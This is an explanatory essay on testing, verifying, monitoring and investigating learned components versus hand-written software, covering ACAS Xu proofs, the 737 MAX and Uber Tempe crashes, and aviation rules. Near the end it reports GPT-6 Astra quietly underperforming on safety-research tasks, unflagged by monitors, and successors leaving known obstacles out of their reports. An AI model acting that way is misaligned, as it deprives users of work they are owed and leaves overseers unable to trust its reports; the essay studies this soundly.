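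People are inconsistent too. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to reworded questions about values about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models gave matching answers every time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a simple problem can trip up people and models in similar ways. A model may therefore be an improvement when it replaces a person's judgment, but when it replaces code, it has to be compared with a program that always gives the same answer to the same question.

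### Hand-written code surprises its makers too

Ordinary software has also failed in ways nobody expected. Two closely spaced calls disabled a switch at AT&T, and a reused flag at Knight Capital restarted a function abandoned nine years earlier. Kästner writes in the chapter *Safety* that accidents often happen when components interact in unexpected ways, even though each works as specified. Sculley and colleagues used Knight's loss as a warning. They added that a mature machine-learning system may be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest ordinary code that moves data in and out, so some of its unexpected behaviour will have nothing to do with learning.

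Most of the causes described above have counterparts in hand-written software. Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs that each passed 200 random tests, but some later failed far more often than others, much as D'Amour's networks differed on distorted images. The Patriot was used against faster missiles than its designers had planned for. Knight Capital's flag is an example of how a change in one part of a program can alter what another part does.

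The main difference is that engineers can find faults in ordinary code by reading it, without running it, but nobody can yet do the same with the parameters of a large network. AT&T's engineers found their fault by reading the code, and an engineer reading the Patriot's code could have found the places that lacked the new clock routine. Reading millions of lines is slow, and people miss things, but it works on any part they have time to read.

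The effects of a repair are also harder to predict in a learned component than in written code, though the difference is one of degree. Adding the missing brackets to the altitude alarm changes its output only for aircraft above 500 feet that are sinking fast, and an engineer can prove this from the code. In a large program, a fix may have side effects that nobody notices, as AT&T's update did. Retraining a network on the cases it got wrong can change its answer to any input, including ones it used to get right, and engineers have to rerun their tests to find out which answers changed.

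## 2016 to 2026: Testing and proving the behaviour of neural networks

Structural coverage, which avionics engineers use to look for gaps in their tests, is almost useless for a neural network. The program that runs a network does the same multiplications and additions whatever the image shows, so one test runs nearly all of the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input ran 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested. MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure for airliner software, adds little because the code contains few decisions. A network that recognises low altitude and one that doesn't can run the same code and differ only in their parameters.

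### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the network's small units, and counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The random input that ran all the code covered fewer than 10% of the neurons. The researchers then wrote a program that altered images to activate more neurons, and found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy.

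Activating a neuron in a test shows less than running a line of code, because a neuron's effect depends on how large its output is and on the other neurons' outputs. The two-parameter altitude classifier has only one unit. A test at 300 feet activates it and so achieves 100% neuron coverage, but misses the fault between 490 and 500 feet.

High coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons, and reports that there was still unusual behaviour to find after that. Pei's figure probably differs because of the choice of network and threshold.

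Researchers responded with finer measures of coverage. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside the expected range, and a third compares a test's pattern of activity with those from the training data. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven such measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

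Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier study and confirmed that searching for high neuron coverage finds fewer defects than gradient-based methods, the kind used to make adversarial examples. The coverage search did find some different defects, which were not repaired by retraining the networks on gradient-based examples.

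The best case for coverage comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which argued that earlier measures failed because they looked at neurons one at a time. It proposed measuring how much the outputs of a whole layer vary together, and reported that this tracked a test set's ability to reveal faults. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found a basic flaw in this measure, which is that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5. The 2021 method avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum,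 so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues add that coverage and fault-finding are different, since a test set made up only of unusual cases might find many faults while covering little. The same is true of ordinary code, but there an engineer can read the lines that the tests didn't execute, which isn't possible with inactive neurons.

### Tests without an answer key

A test is only useful if somebody can tell whether the output is right. Testers call the source of right answers an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem. The specification is the oracle for the altitude rule, but a person usually has to label every image used to test a camera network, which limits how many tests can be run. Some inputs are hard even for experts to label. Pei and colleagues give the example of a security professional who may have to run a program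 file to find out whether it is malicious.

Testers can look for mistakes without labelling images by giving the same input to several networks trained for the same job. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is wrong. This method misses any mistake that all the networks share, the same weakness that Knight and Leveson found in their students' programs. Testers can also use rules that relate one answer to another. For example, darkening a photograph slightly should not reverse the steering angle, and testers can check this without knowing the ideal angle.

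### A two-gigabyte table and 45 small networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become the standard test case for proofs about neural networks. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for a huge number of encounters in advance and stored the results in a lookup table, which provides a nearly complete set of answers for checking a network. Even a reduced version of the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

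Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the result, 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach similar heights. It takes five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder"
- the direction of the intruder
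- the direction in which the intruder is heading
- the speeds of both aircraft (two inputs)

The network scores five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3 degrees a second.

Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so tests can't cover every case. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that also covered the untested cases.

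### A proof on two neurons

A smaller network, adapted from an example in their paper, shows how such a proof works. Let x be an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The network calculates how large a steering correction to make:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
correction = a + b
```

Each of the first two lines is a neuron. The function max(0, …), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An engineer wants to prove that the correction, a + b, never exceeds 1. The verification program searches for a value of x between −1 and 1 for which a + b is greater than 1.

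The program first works out simple limits. Since x is at most 1, a is at most 1, and so is b. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which does not rule out an exception. This estimate is too loose because it ignores that a and b can't both be large.

So the program splits the problem into cases:

- If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0. The correction equals x, which is at most 1.
- If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x. The correction equals −x, which is also at most 1.

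Neither case contains an exception, and together the two cases cover every number from −1 to 1. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.95, that anyone could check by running the network.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons. If every one could be on or off, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues developed, avoids checking most of them. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only if five repairs haven't settled it. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method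 is fast on every network.

### What the proofs found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
| Much the same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
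| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False |

The last row shows a real fault. Reluplex produced an encounter in which the network's output differed from the lookup table's, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The developers planned to fix it by retraining the network, which would mean rerunning all the proofs for that network.

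The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was wrong, as it was at Warsaw, but this time engineers discovered the error without an accident.

These proofs cover only ten properties, which do not describe everything the networks should do. They concern the networks' advice and do not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its results were strictly guaranteed.

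### How large a network anyone can verify

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The ACAS Xu problems, which originally took between seconds and days each, now have a time limit of 116 seconds. The second-place tool, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding program Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems.

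An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. Only 18 of the problems involved that classifier, and some of those concerned changes to a single pixel, so the overall success rate shows little about networks of that size. The kind of property matters as much as the number of parameters. Because an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, a tool can prove something about a whole range of encounters, whereas the usual property for an image classifier is that small changes to one particular photograph will not change the answer.

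Even this takes a lot of computing time. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that researchers trained to make such proofs easier. One of them classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verification tool could prove that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. When the limit was 8 levels, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove this for 35.5%. Across six networks, 5% of the proof attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

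The competition's language problems involved networks with about 4,000 parameters. A much larger model first turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs covered only the small network that classified the list. Nobody can prove comparable properties for an entire language model of the kind used to run agents.

Verification tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool did so 955 times because of a late change to its code. Rounding is a problem here too, because a result very close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network.

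For networks that interpret camera images, the hardest obstacle may be stating what to prove. The National Academies committee points out that nobody knows how to specify mathematically that an image contains a car. A tool can prove that a network gives the same answer for all slightly altered copies of a photograph, but a person has to say that the photograph shows a car. The committee concluded that engineers have to rely on testing for large networks.

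### Estimating a failure rate

Testing can still produce a number. As with ordinary software, a network's failure rate depends on how often it receives the inputs it gets wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expresses this as a sum:

probability of failure = the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the network gets wrong

Suppose a network that reads runway signs misses 10% of them in fog and 0.1% otherwise. At an airport that is foggy 1% of the time, it misses about 0.2% of signs. At an airport that is foggy 20% of the time, the same network misses about 2.1%, or about ten times as many.

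Levy and Perl recommend RoMA, a statistical method that needs no access to a network's parameters. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of one input and, for each copy, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. RoMA then fits a bell curve to these values and calculates how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. On ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count was possible, the estimates were within 1% of the true probability and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours.

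That would be good enough for comparing two networks, but if the 1% is an absolute difference, it is far too coarse to support a claim of one failure in a million. Estimates of very small probabilities depend on the extreme end of the bell curve, where few or no samples exist to check it, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the figures do not always follow such a curve. The method also covers only random changes, not the worst-case change an attacker would look for.

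### What driverless cars have shown

Cars provide the largest body of evidence from real use. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/λ rule, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

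Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet in the United States, said in February 2026 that the fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles in total. Human drivers would average about two deaths over that distance, so Waymo's record on deaths is not yet much evidence of whether its cars are safer or less safe than human drivers.

Injuries are much more common, so the evidence on them is better. Waymo researchers compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. The size of the reduction was therefore uncertain, but it was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers worked for Waymo and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by errors in the comparison alone.

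The total combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Strictly, the calculation starts again with each update. In practice, the old miles are still some evidence about a new version if it keeps the same sensors and safeguards and performs as well on recordings of past drives, but there is no formula for how much weight to give them.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars kept driving past stopped school buses, including at least five times after the company said it had updated the software. Waymo issued a recall in December. The incidents hardly affected the injury statistics, although they would have mattered to parents in Austin.

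### Watching the network while it runs

Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and limit the damage. A runtime monitor is a simple, checkable component that watches a complex one and overrides it when a limit is crossed. Suppose a learned autopilot must stay above 500 feet. Once a second, a monitor reads the height and the rate of descent, in feet per second, from its own instruments:

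```
if height - 6 * descent_rate < 500:
    climb()
else:
    follow(autopilot)
```

The number 6 is the sum of one second until the next check and five seconds for the aircraft to stop descending. At 20 feet a second, it could lose up to 120 feet in that time, so the monitor takes over below 620 feet to keep the aircraft above 500 feet.

Engineers can test these four lines with the methods they use for other avionics code. They have to show that the instruments work, that six seconds is long enough and that climbing is safe, instead of showing that the network never descends too far.

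For ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, the lookup table makes a more thorough safeguard possible. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, tested it on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They built each "safety net" as follows:

1. They trained networks to reproduce the table.
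2. They ran the networks on every point in the table and compared the answers.
3. They stored the correct answer for each point that a network got wrong.

In flight, the system rounds the sensor readings to the nearest point in the table and checks for a stored correction at that point. If there is one, the system uses it. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combined system is right at every point in the table however bad the network is, but a worse network needs a longer list of corrections.

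| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The guarantee holds only at the points. Between them, the system uses the answer for the nearest point, which may not be the best. In 2021, Damour and colleagues used Reluplex and other tools in an earlier version of the method to check whole regions between the points, but only for one pair of speeds.

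Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 gigabytes they say a table-based ACAS X would need. But they tested simplified systems, for which an ordinary table with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the safety net. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. A network might save more memory in the full systems, which have far more points, but the study did not test them.

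### When no simple action is safe

The altitude monitor works because climbing is nearly always safe when an aircraft is too low. In collision avoidance, no single manoeuvre is nearly always safe. A monitor that always turned right would sometimes turn towards the intruder, and choosing which way to turn is the network's job. The safety net avoids this problem only because somebody has already calculated the answer for every point in the table. No such table exists for driving through a city.

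A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. To pull over instead, the car has to detect whether the next lane is clear, and it may have to rely on the same cameras and networks that the monitor has just overridden.

The National Academies committee suggests a more gradual response. If a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, which gives the system a better view and more time. This helps only when the system detects its own uncertainty, so it doesn't help if the system misses the object completely or misidentifies it with high confidence.

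An overly cautious monitor can also cause crashes, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. If the monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly intervenes in one check out of a million, the car will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving.

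## 2018 to 2026: Finding the cause when hand-written and learned components fail

Tests and monitors miss some faults, and investigators then have to work out what went wrong. Official reports on two accidents in 2018 allow a comparison between software with learned components and hand-written software. On 18 March, a test car with learned components in its software, operated by the ride-hailing company Uber, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. On 29 October, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, after hand-written software had acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019 after the same software had acted on another false reading, and 157 people died.

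### One sensor and a five-second wait

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their casings tend to push the nose up when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is large. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counteract the upward push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

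KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, describes the logic. In simplified Python, it looked something like this:

```
while flaps_up and not autopilot_on:
    if sensor_angle > limit(speed):
        trim_nose_down()
        wait_until_pilots_trim()
        wait(5)      # seconds
```

"Trimming" an aircraft means setting the stabiliser so that the pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but `sensor_angle` came from only one. Each of the two flight control computers read the sensor on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on any flight.

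Pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command with their trim switches. This also reset MCAS, so if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The design relied on pilots trimming the aircraft all the way back each time. If they did not, the errors accumulated. For example, if each command moved the stabiliser by 2 degrees and the pilots reversed only 1, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of place after four rounds.

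On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose down. Boeing designed MCAS to override that safeguard, because MCAS had to trim nose down even when the pilot was pulling back.

The day before the Lion Air crash, an engineer fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down several times until the captain switched off the electric trim and the crew trimmed by hand. The captain reported the false speed and altitude warnings to maintenance staff, but did not mention the nose-down movements or switching off the electric trim. On the following flight, the one that crashed, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. That flight's captain countered most of these commands and then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim back far enough.

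### From the flight recorder to the requirements

The flight recorder had logged both sensors, the stabiliser and the pilots' trim switches. Investigators could match the repeated commands to the MCAS logic, then look in Boeing's safety documents for why it was designed that way.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS command as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both crash investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing used, in line with guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted command, could counter it without unusual skill or strength, would re-trim immediately and would follow the procedure they had memorised.

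Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move on its own. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the other effects of that fault. On the real flights, these included a vibrating control column, which warned of a stall, and cockpit alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews of the two crashed aircraft and of the earlier Lion Air flight responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

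MCAS did what its designers had specified, like the braking logic at Warsaw. But investigators also found code that did not meet its requirements. Boeing required a warning on every 737 MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The supplier's software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle indicator, as about 20% of airlines had. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the indicator. According to KNKT, the missing warning contributed to the maintenance engineer's failure to find the faulty sensor.

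The investigators attributed the accident to several factors rather than a single coding error. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian report lists nine, including the reliance on a single sensor.

### Tempe, second by second

Uber's car was a Volvo with added cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

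| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
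| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert to the operator; plan to slow down gradually |

The NTSB does not specify which parts of the software Uber had trained. Labelling objects from sensor data is normally a job for a learned component, and this component never produced the label "pedestrian". The rest of the sequence followed from rules that Uber could explain to investigators:

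- When an object's label changes, ignore its earlier positions.
- Expect vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and objects labelled "other" to stay where they are. Do not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intends to cross.
- If preventing a collision would take very hard braking, wait one second before acting.
- If the maximum permitted braking still cannot prevent the collision after that second, alert the operator and slow down gradually.

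The first rule made the wrong labels more harmful because each new label cleared the record of the object's past positions, which the software used to work out its speed and direction. The software therefore repeatedly treated a woman who was walking across the road as a stationary object that had just appeared.

Uber had introduced the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the wait began.

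By then, braking within Uber's limits could not have prevented the collision, but it could have made it less severe. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had braked immediately within those limits, the impact speed would have been in the low 30s mph instead of 39 mph. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s. Anyone can calculate these speeds because people had written the limits down as numbers.

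The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off while it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by a mobile phone and failed to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of operators. The investigators expected an experimental system to mislabel objects, and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards for when it did. Several changes outside the classifier could have prevented the death or made it less likely, so the crash supports the view that engineers should treat a learned component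 as one more unreliable part.

### What the log left out

The log recorded every label, but not why the software assigned it. One passage in the NTSB report says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the report says the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross the road. The report attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

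That explanation is much vaguer than the one for MCAS, where investigators could name the condition that triggered each command. The training data may have contained few examples of people pushing bicycles across dark roads. To check this, investigators would have needed the training data as well as the log, and probably a retrained network for comparison.

The cause of a failure isn't always clear in conventional systems either. Researchers still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash, and the cause of the November 2026 air traffic ground stop is also disputed.

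### Replaying the crash

Engineers can rerun learned components on the same inputs, which helps investigators. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the Tempe crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included many changes, so the replay does not show how much each one helped.

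Nobody can do the same with a person. The Lion Air captain did not tell the first officer how much trimming the aircraft needed, and KNKT could not determine why. The captain may not have realised how much trim was involved, may have been too busy, or may have thought the first officer would notice. In Tempe, the operator told investigators about using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes.

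With the original software, investigators can also change one thing at a time in the recorded scene. They could remove the bicycle or brighten the scene, for example, and see whether the label becomes "pedestrian". A network's failures may therefore be easier to study than those of a human operator it replaces.

Replays need the recorded inputs and the exact version of the software. They become less reliable once the software acts differently than it did in the original run. If the car brakes earlier, its later sensor readings will differ from the recorded ones, so engineers have to simulate them. An experiment that changes the label shows what the network is sensitive to, but not how training made it that way.

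### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's output from what happens inside it. One older technique scores each pixel in an image by how much a small change to it would affect the output, and displays the scores as a heat map. If a network labels a photo "bicycle" and the map is brightest on the wheels, the wheels might explain the label. But in 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's parameters with random numbers and found that some techniques of this kind still produced nearly the same map, so those maps could not be explaining what the network had learned.

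With newer techniques, researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, such as a wheel. They then suppress or strengthen a pattern and see whether the answer changes, which is better evidence of a cause. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how a language model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total and another computed the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. The researchers said their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

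By late 2026 these techniques could identify some causes inside a network, but engineers still could not reliably find the cause of a given failure in a large model. A recent case at OpenAI shows how much a well-equipped investigation can find.

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling users. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes a test using pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, where one looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and 16% in the others. Its predecessor showed almost no difference.

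OpenAI had the model's parameters, its training history and the reasoning it wrote while working, but the reasoning was of limited use. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the company as saying that in most of the sessions where staff first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The company's automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment either.

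According to IT之家, experiments showed that the gap between the two kinds of task was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six percentage points. In some tests, one of the programs that scored the model's work during that training rated the model relatively favourably when it quietly gave less help. The company also suspected one dataset from another stage of training. When researchers subtracted that dataset's effect from the final model's parameters, the gap disappeared, but other experiments did not confirm that the dataset alone could explain the behaviour.

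OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about safety research. The gap almost vanished when researchers left out every run where the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. They found no sign of a deliberate strategy to obstruct safety work, though they could not rule out motives the model had not written down.

OpenAI had got roughly as far as AT&T's engineers had in 1990 when they knew the December update was to blame but had not yet found the faulty line. AT&T's engineers could then read the code to look for it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond examining a model's written reasoning.

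### Patching and retraining

Finding the cause of a fault is more useful if engineers can fix the fault without breaking something else. The two-parameter altitude classifier wrongly gave no warning between 490 and 500 feet. In a hand-written rule with the same fault, a programmer would change 490 to 500, which would affect only the heights in between.

Suppose an engineer instead trains the classifier on one more example, 495 feet with the label "alarm". A single training step, with the same formula as before, changes w from −2 to about −1.74 and b from 9.8 to about 9.85. The alarm now sounds at 495 feet, but the threshold has risen to 566 feet, so the alarm also sounds wrongly between 500 and 566 feet. More examples would bring the threshold back down, but each one changes the score at every height.

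Boeing's repair to MCAS was closer to changing the 490. The new software compares the readings from the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also allows only one command each time the angle becomes too steep, and limits that command so pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes only make MCAS do less, so engineers could concentrate on whether the aircraft was safe to fly without its help.

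The repair still took a long time. The FAA (2021) drew up a list of design issues for Boeing to address, and the aircraft was cleared to fly again 20 months after it was grounded in March 2019. Even when engineers can check a change, the checking can be slow, especially if the original safety assessment was wrong.

Repairing a learned component also requires new data. The National Academies committee says that if a car encounters a new kind of vehicle, developers have to collect examples for training and testing, retrain the vision system and adapt the software that plans the car's movements.

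Uber could fix part of its problem without retraining. It changed the rules so that the software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and so that it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also let the car brake hard when braking could not prevent a collision but would reduce its force.

Removing the one-second wait was harder to check because the effect depended on how often the rest of the system raised false alarms, which nobody could work out from the rule itself. Uber therefore shortened the wait in stages while testing the results. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

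Developers can monitor a language model and restrict its tools, but much of the behaviour they want to correct comes from its parameters. OpenAI released two successors to GPT-6 Astra in mid-November 2026. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both performed about as well as the earlier model on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. They were also worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. A new version combines many changes to training, so developers cannot tell from these results alone which change was responsible.

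## 2020 to 2026: Aviation writes rules for learned components

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that new software is safe before putting it into service. Under DO-178, the standard for airliner software, much of the evidence consists of links from each requirement to the code that meets it, and a neural network has no such code. Since 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA and a joint industry committee have been working out what evidence could replace those links. By late 2026 they had written hundreds of pages of guidance, most of it still in draft.

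### Where the chain breaks

In an ordinary project, engineers derive low-level requirements from high-level ones and can explain each link. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, says that with a learned component, "those links are broken". Nobody writes the low-level requirements, and the trained network takes their place.

The two-parameter altitude classifier has the same problem. A reviewer can check that the aircraft's computer multiplies the height by −2 and adds 9.8, and can trace the code back to those parameters. But no requirement explains why they have those values.

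Learned components also make failure analysis harder. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail and work out the effects. The FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a neural network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which could leave the list incomplete.

The FAA does not think it needs new regulations for "learned AI", meaning networks that stop changing before they fly. Existing regulations require a system to perform its intended function and its designer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level, whatever the technology. But engineers lack an accepted way to show that a network meets these requirements. The FAA treats "learning AI", which keeps adjusting its parameters in service, as a research topic, because nobody could approve each new version before it was used.

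Companies had begun proposing neural networks for small aircraft, and EASA decided that its specifications did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement that a regulator imposes on an unusual design. It requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in guidance that EASA had published four months earlier as a first attempt. A company can therefore seek approval before the general rules exist, but it has to meet objectives that EASA is still revising.

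### Who decides, the pilot or the program?

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. The levels in this table are those that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, and the examples show how one skill, recognising a runway, could appear at each of them:

| Level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts recorded landing videos by type of runway |
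| 1 | Assists a person | Outlines the runway on a cockpit display |
| 2 | Decides or acts under a person's oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot watches |
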